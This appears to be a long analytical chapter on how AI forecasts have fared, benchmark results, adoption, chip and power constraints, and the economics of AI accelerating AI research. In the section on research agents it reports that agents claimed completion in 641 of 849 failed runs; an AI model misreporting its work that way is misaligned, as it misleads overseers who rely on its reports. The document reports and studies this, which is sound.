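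Forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive have moved earlier. *Timeline of AI timelines* reports that the 2022 survey gave it a 50% chance of arriving by about 2059, and *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) gives 2047 for a repeat of the survey in 2023. On Metaculus, a website that scores volunteers' forecasts, the expected date for a first general AI system moved from 2055 in January 2022 to 2033 in June 2025. Forecasters came to think their earlier dates were too late, but whether they are right will be known only when such a system arrives or the new dates pass.

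### Contests on test scores

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of test questions that researchers use to compare AI systems. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, paid professional forecasters to predict the best AI scores on four benchmarks over the next four years. One was MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics competitions on which the best system then scored 6.9%. He reported the first results in *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022).

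The forecasters predicted that AI would score 12.7% on MATH by the end of June 2022, and it scored 50.3%. They had not expected it to pass 50% until 2025. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams in dozens of subjects, they predicted 57.1%, and the result was about 68%. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a group with a strong forecasting record, to forecast MATH for 2026, and they gave about a one in four chance that the score would be above 50.3%. Only one of the four benchmarks, a test of whether AI can recognise pictures that someone has altered to fool it, improved more slowly than forecast.

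The 50.3% came from Minerva, a model Google announced on the day of the deadline. A day earlier the best score was about 7%, so the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. This one error is therefore weak evidence of whether forecasts tend to be too high or too low. The next year's result is stronger evidence that these forecasts were too low. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports a best score of 69.6% by June 2023, well above what the original forecasters had expected for 2025.

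Forecasters could also learn. In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own forecasts of MATH and MMLU scores for June 2023. The MATH result fell slightly below the middle of his range, and the MMLU result fell somewhat above the middle. He had listed the ways a system might improve, such as larger models and better prompting, and estimated the gain from each. Most of those improvements happened, although he forgot that larger models usually train on more data.

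The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger tournament in 2022 with 169 people. Some were specialists in AI, climate, biology or nuclear weapons. Others were *superforecasters*, people without special expertise who had done unusually well in earlier forecasting contests. By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers, and the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compared them with the forecasts.

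| Question | Superforecasters | Specialists | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of the score AI reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | It happened |
| Chance of the score AI reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | It happened |
| Chance of the score AI reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% | It happened |
| Chance of AI gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | July 2025 |
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, 2024 | $4.50 per kg | $3.50 per kg | $7.50 per kg |
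| Carbon dioxide captured from the air, 2024 | 0.32 million tonnes | 0.60 million tonnes | 0.01 million tonnes |

This is the most direct test so far of whether forecasts err in opposite directions for physical and information technologies. The superforecasters answered questions about both. They underestimated progress in AI and overestimated progress in hydrogen and carbon capture, the latter by a factor of 32.

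The sample is small, however. A better language model raises all four AI results together, and hydrogen and carbon capture both depend on energy prices and government support, so the six rows amount to perhaps two independent cases. The specialists expected faster progress than the superforecasters in every row, which made their forecasts more accurate than the superforecasters' on AI and less accurate on climate technology. General optimism about technology would have produced the same pattern without special knowledge of either field.

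Over all 38 questions, the average individual in either group did no better than two mechanical rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other extending the current trend. Combining everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but the combined forecasts still did no better than the trend rule.

### From late 2025 to late 2026

School problems have known answers and take a few hours at most, so the surprises might not extend to real work. To test this, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) built the *Remote Labor Index*. They gave AI agents freelance projects that clients had paid people to do, and people judged whether each result was at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%, about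 twice the score of the company's previous model.

That is four doublings in thirteen months. As with solar power's share of energy, the trend cannot continue, because a fifth doubling would reach 83% and a sixth would exceed 100%. A straight-line forecast from the 2025 trend would have been far too low, but forecasts that extend the growth of 2026 will soon be too high.

Each ARC-AGI-3 puzzle is a small interactive world whose rules the player has to work out without instructions. When the ARC Prize Foundation (2026) introduced the test in March, in *ARC-AGI-3*, people could solve every puzzle, and the leading models scored below 1%. In November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with software adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard software, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. A forecast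 of the best score by November would therefore need to specify the test software as well as the date.

The longest-range forecasts to be overtaken by results are about mathematics. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts how likely AI was to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. In 2000 a foundation offered a million dollars for solving each of these seven famous problems. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a quarter of the experts put the chance at 81%, and another quarter put it at 30%.

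The first solution came about a year later, in September 2026, when OpenAI released one for the problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Independent mathematicians ran it through several checkers the next day, and it passed. The experts who gave 30% had thought such a result would probably not come before 2040.

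Other results suggest that this success was not isolated. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, LessWrong writer djbinder (2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as settled by mathematicians and AI systems in six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025.

These results come close to the milestone that researchers in 2016 placed furthest away. It required AI to "routinely and autonomously" prove theorems worthy of top journals, and also to choose which theorems to prove. Grace and colleagues' combined median forecast was 43 years, or about 2059. In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts from one model, most of them produced with a single prompt per problem (Mowshowitz 2026, *New Math from OpenAI*). That work was routine and largely autonomous, but OpenAI supplied the roughly 4,000 problems, so the model did not decide what was worth proving. On a strict reading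 the milestone is still unmet, but the forecast looks decades too late on the part that most people thought hard.

### Recent forecasts that were too early

Not all recent forecasts were too cautious. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that medical schools should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better within five years, or perhaps ten. Software did become good at reading many kinds of scan, but hospitals still employ and train radiologists. Hinton's forecast about capability was fairly close, but his advice also assumed that hospitals would replace radiologists with the software.

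Elon Musk's predicted dates for advanced AI moved closer as AI improved. In May 2022 he forecast AGI by 2029, according to *Timeline of AI timelines*. In April 2024 he guessed that AI would be smarter than any single person by about the end of 2025. Around the end of 2025, the best agent could match professionals on about one freelance project in forty. His more cautious 2022 forecast has three years left.

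In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expected AI to be writing 90% of code within three to six months. That had not happened across the software industry by September, though that autumn Amodei said it was true at Anthropic.

The State of AI Report, an annual survey of the field, publishes predictions for the next twelve months and marks them a year later. Its *Predictions* describes the misses as mostly about "timing, more than direction". In 2018 the editors predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip firms would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China. They marked this wrong in 2019, but by 2022 chips were central to American export controls. In 2023 they predicted that someone would spend over $1 billion training one model. They marked this wrong a year later, but it subsequently came true.

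Forecasts with twelve-month deadlines turn out too early more often than longer-range ones, because a slow development has little time to arrive. They can also be too late. In January 2026 the newsletter Planned Obsolescence made several predictions for the year, including one about AI's *time horizon*, the length of software task, measured in a skilled person's working time, that AI can complete half the time. The newsletter's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that this forecast already looked too conservative by early March. The newsletter had also predicted that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal. By the summer its author considered that prediction overtaken by events, though what counted was somewhat ambiguous.

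The early forecasts that failed were mostly about broad outcomes, such as human-level intelligence or the end of an occupation, while those that proved too late were mostly about named tests. The shift since the 1960s from overestimating progress to underestimating it may therefore come partly from a change in the questions. Enthusiasts in 1960 forecast human-level AI within twenty years, and some still do, but researchers now also forecast scores on specific tests, and even optimists have often forecast scores that were too low.

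### Capability and adoption

Use of AI has grown far more slowly than its test scores. About a quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). Among computing and publishing firms, more than 60% do. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* reported in August that 37% of the companies surveyed saw any effect of AI on operating profit, the same share as before.

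Those surveys partly describe older systems. Companies answering McKinsey in the summer of 2026 were reporting on tools they had bought months earlier, when agents failed at the great majority of freelance projects. The figures are compatible with either slow adoption or a delay of a year or two. A rise in the profit figure during 2027 would favour the delay.

Programming is a better comparison because programmers adopted AI early and leave detailed records. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Downloads did not rise to match the extra releases.

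A simple calculation shows how a large gain can shrink like this. Suppose that writing code takes 36% of the work behind a release, and that AI makes this part 2.8 times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged. The total time falls to 0.64 + 0.36 ÷ 2.8, or 77% of what it was, which allows 30% more releases. Even if coding took no time, releases would rise by only 56%, because deciding what to build, reviewing it and persuading people to use it would take as long as before. The 36% is only an illustration, since activity counts are not the same as speed.

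Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, apply this reasoning to society as a whole. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and consider it transformative, but they argue that the speed at which people and organisations change will limit its effects more than the technology's progress will. In their example, AI may well find promising drugs faster, but each drug then needs years of clinical trials, so the discoveries would have to wait for testing.

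Kapoor and colleagues also ask how far regulators could safely shorten the trials, for instance by replacing some of them with computer simulation. They criticise both those who expect superintelligence to remove such obstacles and those who want to keep existing institutions as they are. Two of the three had made a similar case in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), where they compared AI with electricity and the Internet. They called these technologies "normal" because people took decades to absorb them, however large their effects.

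The history of computing gives Kapoor and colleagues' argument some support, since office workers kept using more paper for two decades after the paperless office was predicted. But mobile phone use exceeded forecasts once prices fell. The argument is strongest where mistakes are dangerous or the law requires a human signature. It is weaker where a single customer can buy a finished piece of work, as in the freelance projects, because that customer does not have to reorganise anything.

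### AI that speeds up AI research

Those who expect much faster change reply that AI research itself escapes most of these obstacles. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a view, which it associates with the scenario *AI 2027*, that automating AI research will bring a surge in AI's abilities. The argument is that AI companies write software and run experiments on computers, and can adopt their own tools overnight without asking a regulator. Better AI would then produce better AI sooner, and the gains would compound. A system far more capable than people could then help remove the other obstacles, for example by designing better trials or starting new companies with no old habits to change.

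On the first step, OpenAI estimated in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) that in October its agents completed 46% of the research tasks given to them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. As in the calculation about software releases, if AI instantly did 46% of all the work, people would finish the rest in 54% of the time, a speed-up of less than twofold. The gain becomes large only when AI can do nearly everything, and it is unclear whether the doubling between March and October will lead to that. Experiments also need computing power, which AI cannot produce simply by writing code.

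Kapoor and colleagues doubt that AI is making progress on the hardest part of research, and see a "growing chasm" between its performance on tasks whose results are easy to verify and on open-ended tasks. Their evidence includes *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), which compared agents with two human teams that were preparing conference papers. Each agent started from the same point as one of the teams, with a computing budget but no scientific help. The human researchers then reviewed the agents' papers and gave them scores of 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. One reviewer thought the agent had chosen its methods after seeing the results, and both found the writing impenetrable.

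Before the result, survey respondents gave a median 30% chance that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance, so most expected the failure. This is one of the few scored forecasts on an open-ended task, and it was not too pessimistic. However, the test covered only two papers, the reviewers were the agents' competitors, and the agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic has since replaced with stronger models.

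Agents can also report that they have finished a task when they have failed. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a review of the field, describes a test of ten models in one agent program, in which 641 of the 849 failed runs ended with a message that the work was complete. A researcher who has to check every result saves less time than the success rate suggests. In mathematics, computers can do the checking, which may be why AI has advanced much faster there than in designing experiments.

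### What benchmark forecasts can show

Since 2021, AI has repeatedly reached given scores on defined tests sooner than forecasters expected. This was true of paid forecasters, superforecasters and specialists, and of tests in mathematics, reading and general knowledge. This record is good evidence that the failures of the 1960s are a poor guide to what AI can do on such tasks.

The tests are an unrepresentative sample of tasks, though. Someone has to decide whether each forecast came true, so contest organisers prefer tasks with a clear answer. AI companies can train models on the same kind of task, because a computer can mark millions of attempts. AI therefore improves fastest on the questions that are easiest to forecast about, and the record makes forecasters of AI look more cautious than they may be in general. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI, whose work appears in its *AI in math*, argues that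 a benchmark that is still hard for the best models must lack at least one of four features: being text only, being short, being easy to grade, or testing something that human experts do better.

Test scores also have a maximum, so a benchmark cannot measure further progress once a model gets everything right, and a forecast of 95% or 100% cannot be much too low. The Remote Labor Index avoids some of these faults because it uses real projects that people judge, but it leaves out everything a freelancer does before the project begins, such as finding the client and agreeing on what the client wants.

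Accuracy in forecasting test scores also does not show whose longer-range forecasts deserve trust. In the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on the questions settled by 2025 had almost no correlation with their views on the risks of the coming century. Someone who predicted the Olympiad gold medal may know more about language models, but that knowledge helps little in predicting how long hospitals, courts or tax offices will take to use them.

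## Chips, electricity and data centres as limits on AI

AI agents that do research run on computers, which depend on several physical industries. Factories make the processors and memory, packaging plants join the two, data centres house thousands of the finished units, and power companies supply the electricity. A shortage at one stage holds up all the later ones, so forecasting steady growth in compute means forecasting several physical technologies at once.

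### Making the chips

Very few companies can make the processors that leading AI models run on, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes most of them. Announced opening dates for new factories are not very reliable. In January 2022 Intel said that a factory in Ohio would start production in 2025, and in February 2025 it moved the date to 2030 or 2031. TSMC announced a factory in Arizona in 2020 and planned to start production in 2024. It postponed the start to 2025 because it lacked skilled workers, but then began at the end of 2024. Intel was short of customers and money, so its delay is weak evidence about how fast anyone can build. But even TSMC's factory, which started on schedule, took more than four years, so the chips of 2028 will come mostly from factories that already exist or are under construction.

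After a factory makes the chips, a packaging plant mounts each processor beside its memory on a slab of silicon that carries the wiring between them. TSMC dominates this step too. In July 2023 its chief executive, C. C. Wei, expected the shortage of packaging capacity to ease towards the end of 2024. A year later he expected it to last through 2025 and hoped for relief in 2026, although TSMC was more than doubling its capacity in 2024. His first forecast was wrong because orders for AI chips grew faster than TSMC had planned for, much as the mobile phone market outgrew its forecasts.

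High-bandwidth memory (HBM), which AI processors use, is now scarce. Manufacturers make it by stacking memory chips and running thousands of connections up through the stack. In 2026, the International Energy Agency (IEA) reported in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that an HBM shortage had developed within six months and would probably last until at least the end of 2027.

Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, shows how the tightest limit on output can move from one part of the supply chain to another. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as Huawei in 2026, and that Chinese memory production will narrow the gap to 11 times in 2028. But over the same period, Nvidia's lead in calculation per gigabyte of memory will grow from nearly 3 times to 9 times. Multiplying the two gives a total gap of about 200 times in 2026 and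 still about 100 times in 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of HBM in 2028, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's. Huawei plans to compensate by stacking circuits vertically, but Epoch AI does not expect the first AI chip built this way until 2030.

Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest in China. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts its capacity at the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100s, rising to 141,000 in early 2028. Its capacity is about 7% of that of the world's largest site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026). Horinger's computers draw 170 megawatts, or about 2.1 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent, compared with about 1.3 in Nvidia's own H100 servers. China has plenty of electricity to cover the extra use, so its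 constraint is chips.

### Powering the data centres

American companies can buy better chips but often cannot connect them to the grid quickly. Berkeley Lab found that power plants starting up in 2023 had typically waited about five years after applying for a connection, compared with less than two years for plants built between 2000 and 2007. The IEA's April 2025 report estimated that new transmission lines take four to eight years in advanced economies and that about a fifth of planned data-centre projects were at risk of delay.

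Developers have tried to avoid the queue for grid connections by burning natural gas on site. Orders for gas turbines rose by 70% in 2025, and turbines are now scarce as well. The IEA estimates that on-site plants need 30% to 70% more capacity to cover breakdowns and sudden peaks. Using satellite tracking, it found that builders had cleared land or begun construction for only about a fifth of the on-site gas projects planned in the United States. The agency thinks such plants could provide 15 to 27 gigawatts by 2030, at most a quarter of the roughly 108 gigawatts it expects data centres to need on average by then.

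The power density of AI servers rose elevenfold between 2020 and 2025, and the IEA expects another fourfold rise by 2027, when a rack the size of a large refrigerator could draw as much power at its peak as 65 households. The load can swing by more than half of capacity within a second, so operators are adding batteries. Whitney's argument that power ties a machine's parts together now applies to whole data centres, because designers have to plan chips, cooling, wiring and power supply as one system.

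Even so, the IEA's electricity forecast has held up. In April 2025 it expected data centres worldwide to use about 945 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2030, slightly more than Japan's total consumption, according to The Star's *AI surge to double data centre electricity demand by 2030* (2025). The agency's 2026 update raised the 2030 forecast to 950 TWh. Data centres used 485 TWh in 2025, up 17% from the year before, as the agency had projected. Over the same period AI exceeded many forecasts of its test scores, so AI could exceed expectations without using more electricity than expected.

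The match covers only one year, and it depended on two fast trends that happened to offset each other. The energy needed for a given AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year, while people have taken up uses such as video generation and agents, which can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy per request as a simple text answer. A modest change in either trend would move total energy use away from the forecast.

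The forecast for 2030 also assumes a slowdown. Electricity use in AI-focused data centres grew by 50% in 2025, but the IEA expects it to triple between 2025 and 2030, which is about 25% a year. If it kept growing by 50% a year, it would rise more than sevenfold. The agency expects shortages of equipment and chips to prevent that in the near term, though it thinks electricity use could exceed its forecast after 2030. The forecast therefore depends partly on the supply of high-bandwidth memory, turbines and transformers, and it will be too low if suppliers expand faster than expected.

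Berkeley Lab's forecast that data centres will take 11.8% of American electricity in 2030 is bolder. The United States used about 4,100 TWh in 2024, and the IEA's *The Age of Electricity has arrived, underpinned by strong demand growth* projects that American demand will grow by more than 420 TWh over the five years to 2030. If the total reaches about 4,600 TWh, Berkeley Lab's forecast implies that data centres will use about 540 TWh, up from about 190 TWh in 2024. American data centres would then account for about two-thirds of the growth that the IEA expects in data centres' electricity use worldwide, although they used less than half of the world total in 2024. Both forecasts can be right only if that growth becomes more concentrated in the United States.

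### Money and permission

The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) reports that five technology companies now have more capital spending, most of it on data centres, than the whole world invests in oil and gas production. Their total passed $400 billion in 2025, and the agency expects it to rise another 75% in 2026, to more than $700 billion. The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026) puts future commitments by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle at more than $3 trillion, based on Bloomberg's count. Only part of that is for construction, since it includes leases of up to thirty years and some items unrelated to AI.

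The companies can no longer pay for all of this from their own balance sheets, so construction depends on investors' confidence. Telecommunications companies were in a similar position in 2000, when investors found out how much of the new cable was idle. AI companies currently have too few chips, which makes a repeat less likely while the shortage lasts. But a fall in expected profits could slow the supply of compute before any physical limit does.

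Local opposition is another obstacle to building data centres. On 3 November 2026, voters in ten American states decided 41 local measures on data centres and favoured limiting construction in 40 of them (Bonatesta, 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development*, Ballotpedia). They approved five complete bans, three of them in Ohio, and twelve partial ones. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for certain developments. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) lists electricity bills, land use and local control among voters' concerns.

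Campaigners mainly put measures on the ballot where opposition is already strong, so these votes do not show that 98% of Americans' home towns would refuse a data centre. Each ban also covers only one locality, and a developer can build elsewhere, though this is harder if the project is meant to use a particular substation or gas pipeline. The bans therefore probably delay construction more than they reduce the total that companies eventually build. The constraint here is permission, as Thiel would have predicted, and it applies to the buildings that AI needs rather than to AI itself.

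### How much compute the best models have needed

In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), Epoch AI estimated how large a single training run could be by 2030 if developers kept spending. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train. Epoch AI estimated that electricity would be the first limit, at about 2 × 10²⁹ operations, followed by chip production at about 9 × 10²⁹ and the supply of training data at about 2 × 10³⁰. These central estimates left room for a run ten thousand times as large as GPT-4's, although the ranges were wide.

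Developers have stayed far below those limits. In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most Claude models released that year took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that set performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). If the largest runs had kept growing fourfold a year from GPT-4, as Epoch AI's trend implied, they would have reached more than 3 × 10²⁷ operations by then, over thirty times as much. The disclosure doesn't cover every model, and a commenter on backslashN's *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong thread, thinks Anthropic's largest models probably used more.

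Kaplan's colleague Sam McCandlish said that outsiders had generally overestimated the compute used to train Claude, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家. He also believes Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, though it cannot see their data. If he is right, the other leading companies may be closer to the old trend.

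The figure matters for regulation because governments have used training compute as a sign of which models are dangerous. Since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended lowering the threshold for regulating large developers from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ operations. The LessWrong user backslashN pointed out that many proposed international agreements depend on monitoring the few computing clusters large enough to train advanced models. But by a rough calculation, Horinger, which has only 7% of the capacity of the largest site, could perform 10²⁶ operations in about five weeks at 40% of its chips' peak speed.

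However, besides the final training run, developers need compute to test new ideas in many smaller runs, generate training data, and serve millions of users. According to IT之家, McCandlish credits better algorithms with many of the recent gains in capability but still regards compute as an important foundation of AI research. Both can be true if researchers use large amounts of compute to find the algorithms that reduce the compute each training run needs.

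### Getting more from the same hardware

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives the best-known recent estimate of algorithmic progress. Because models soon outgrow each benchmark, the paper uses 1,324 scores to place 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. A model should score 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals the model's capability. GPT-4's estimated capability is 1.60 and GPT-5's is 2.65.

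They then separated the contribution of compute from that of better methods with the equation

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is the gain from using more compute with the same methods, and b rises as the methods improve. The estimate of k comes from three families of Meta's Llama models. Within each family, Meta used the same recipe at different sizes, so the differences in capability should come from compute alone. The average k was 0.168, which means that ten times the compute adds about 0.39 to capability. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so a year of better methods did as much as multiplying compute by exp(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about six.

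One year of sixfold algorithmic progress is worth about seven years of improvement in the energy efficiency of chips, which has risen by about 29% a year since 2000. Leading models gained about 0.55 a year in total on the scale. By this estimate, capability would still have risen at a little over half that speed if training runs had stopped growing.

The sixfold estimate is very uncertain, as the team acknowledged. The rate is about fivefold a year if k comes from the first Llama family, fourfold from the second and twentyfold from the third, and the whole range runs from 1 to 50. Each family has only four models, and all twelve come from one company. The equation also assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in small and large training runs. For ten-year AI forecasts, sixfold is better treated as the middle of a wide range, because the difference between fourfold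 and sixfold a year compounds to a factor of nearly sixty over a decade.

Patel and Han (2026) measured progress more directly in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, by training small models. They trained the models on combinations of published training recipes and public text collections, using one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. Better text made training 12 times as efficient over the period, and better model design and training methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold in six years, or about 1.9-fold a year, less than a third of the sixfold estimate.

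Several differences could explain the gap. Their largest runs used about 10¹⁹ operations, about a millionth as many as GPT-4's, and public recipes leave out the methods companies keep secret. They also studied only *pretraining*, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. In a later stage, *reinforcement learning*, developers reward the model for good answers. Kaplan's data suggest this stage matters a great deal. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after pretraining, yet scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 did better than its o3 in pretraining but scored lower on the index, 137 against 149.

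Some methods may also help mainly at large scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives the invented example of a design that makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ operations and 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵. A company that never used more compute would miss most of the benefit. Algorithmic progress would then depend partly on growing compute, and freezing the supply of hardware would slow it. Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, accepts this reasoning but thinks the effect is small. He guesses that companies measure their algorithmic progress every few months, when their training runs have grown only a little, and he wants them to publish the data that would settle the question.

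### Whether research needs more compute as well as more researchers

Suppose AI agents could do all the work of AI researchers, so that a company suddenly had a hundred times as much research labour but no more chips. How much faster its research would go depends on how well labour can replace compute. Economists describe this with a production function:

Y = [a × C^r + (1 − a) × L^r]^(1/r)

Y is research output, C is the compute available for experiments and L is research labour, human or artificial. The weight a sets the relative importance of compute and labour, and r sets how easily one can replace the other. Many writers use the *elasticity of substitution*, 1 ÷ (1 − r), instead of r. An elasticity above 1 means extra labour can largely make up for missing compute, and an elasticity below 1 means research needs both.

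In the table, C = L = 1 and a = 0.5 at the start, so output is 1. Labour then rises while compute stays fixed.

| r | Elasticity | Output with 100 times the labour | Output with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 30 | Unlimited |
| 0 | 1 | 10 | Unlimited |
| −0.25 | 0.8 | 5.3 | 16 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.98 | 2 |

With r = −1, a company that hires more researchers without adding compute cannot even double its output, however many it hires. With r = 0.5, a hundred times as many researchers would get thirty times as much done, by designing better experiments and choosing more carefully which to run. With r = −0.25, compute does cap output, but a hundred times the labour would still do more than five years of research in one. Someone can therefore believe firmly in compute bottlenecks and still expect a period of very fast progress.

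*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over that decade. If compute and labour are easy to substitute for each other, companies should have responded by using far more compute per employee, and they did. The estimated elasticity was 2.58, so when wages rose by 10% relative to the price of compute, companies used about 28% more compute per employee. That corresponds to r = 0.61, and a hundred times the labour would raise output about 35-fold.

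They then tried a different measure of compute. Results from small models can mislead, so researchers may need to test ideas on models close in size to the best ones. As the best models grew, the price of each such test rose faster than wages. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on compute, which suggests that they could not do without the tests. This measure gave an elasticity of −0.10. The model does not allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing unless compute grows too.

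So the same 27 yearly observations support opposite conclusions, depending on whether researchers need a certain amount of compute or a certain number of large experiments. Neither estimate is strong, because Whitfill and Wu did not know how much compute the companies used for research. They assumed it was always a third of the companies' training compute, a ratio from a press report on OpenAI's spending in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of large experiments a company could run, which is one of the inputs whose effect they wanted to measure. The ratio would also be badly wrong if Epoch AI's 2025 estimate is right that only a minority of OpenAI's research and training compute in 2024 went into the final runs of models it released.

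The staff records also mixed researchers with salespeople, and some of the wages were estimates. A more fundamental problem is that the data come from a period when all the extra labour was human. No company in the sample had a hundred times as many researchers as its computers could support, so both estimates extrapolate far beyond the observed conditions.

Easy substitution is not enough by itself to make AI progress explosive, meaning that its growth rate keeps rising. New ideas also have to stay easy enough to find. Whitfill and Wu assume that algorithms improve at a rate proportional to

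A^φ × Y^λ

where A is the quality of existing algorithms. The exponent φ measures how much existing progress helps or hinders further progress, and λ is below 1 when researchers working in parallel duplicate each other's work. If labour replaces compute easily, progress is explosive when φ + λ is more than 1. With an elasticity of exactly 1, λ counts only in proportion to labour's weight. Suppose φ is 0.5, λ is 0.7 and labour's weight is 0.55. The sum is 1.2 in the first case and 0.885 in the second, so the same research conditions produce an explosion in one and not in the other.

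If the elasticity is below 1, explosive growth requires φ alone to be greater than 1. If φ were that high, human researchers with a fixed supply of compute could have caused an explosion without help from AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider implausible.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) distinguishes the compute that a company uses for experiments, for running its AI researchers and for training the next model, and adds data as another possible bottleneck. The AI researchers in the thought experiment run on the same chips as the experiments, so adding researchers can leave less compute for experiments. With an elasticity of 1 and a labour weight of 0.55, a company that moved half its experimental compute to running more AI researchers would need 76% more research labour to make up for a 27% loss of output. The table overstates the benefit of AI labour to the extent that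 the labour uses up compute needed for experiments.

Explosive growth is easier in models that leave out this problem. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) examines when AI labour can substitute for human labour, and its author says it does not describe cases in which training or experimental compute prevents an explosion.

### What happened at Anthropic

The most direct evidence comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, into how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and observed no bottleneck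 that would stop the pace from increasing further.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning behind these conclusions. METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it.

METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) thinks this share is too high. If AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company had a good reason to give them more compute for experiments. Tadepalli uses a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. This is the production function with r = 0 and slightly more weight on labour. Doubling both labour and compute doubles progress,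 but doubling labour alone raises it by only 46%. After accounting for the extra compute, Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below half.

A twofold acceleration also doesn't show which row of the table is right. With r = 0.5, a company would need less than four times the labour to double its output, whereas with r = −1 it would need either an enormous increase in labour or a modest increase together with more compute, and Anthropic's compute was growing. A fourfold acceleration with no extra compute would rule out r = −1 at equal weights. Ajeya Cotra, who writes Planned Obsolescence, calculated in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Whether it would compound is disputed, because in the bottom two rows each further increase in labour adds less than the last.

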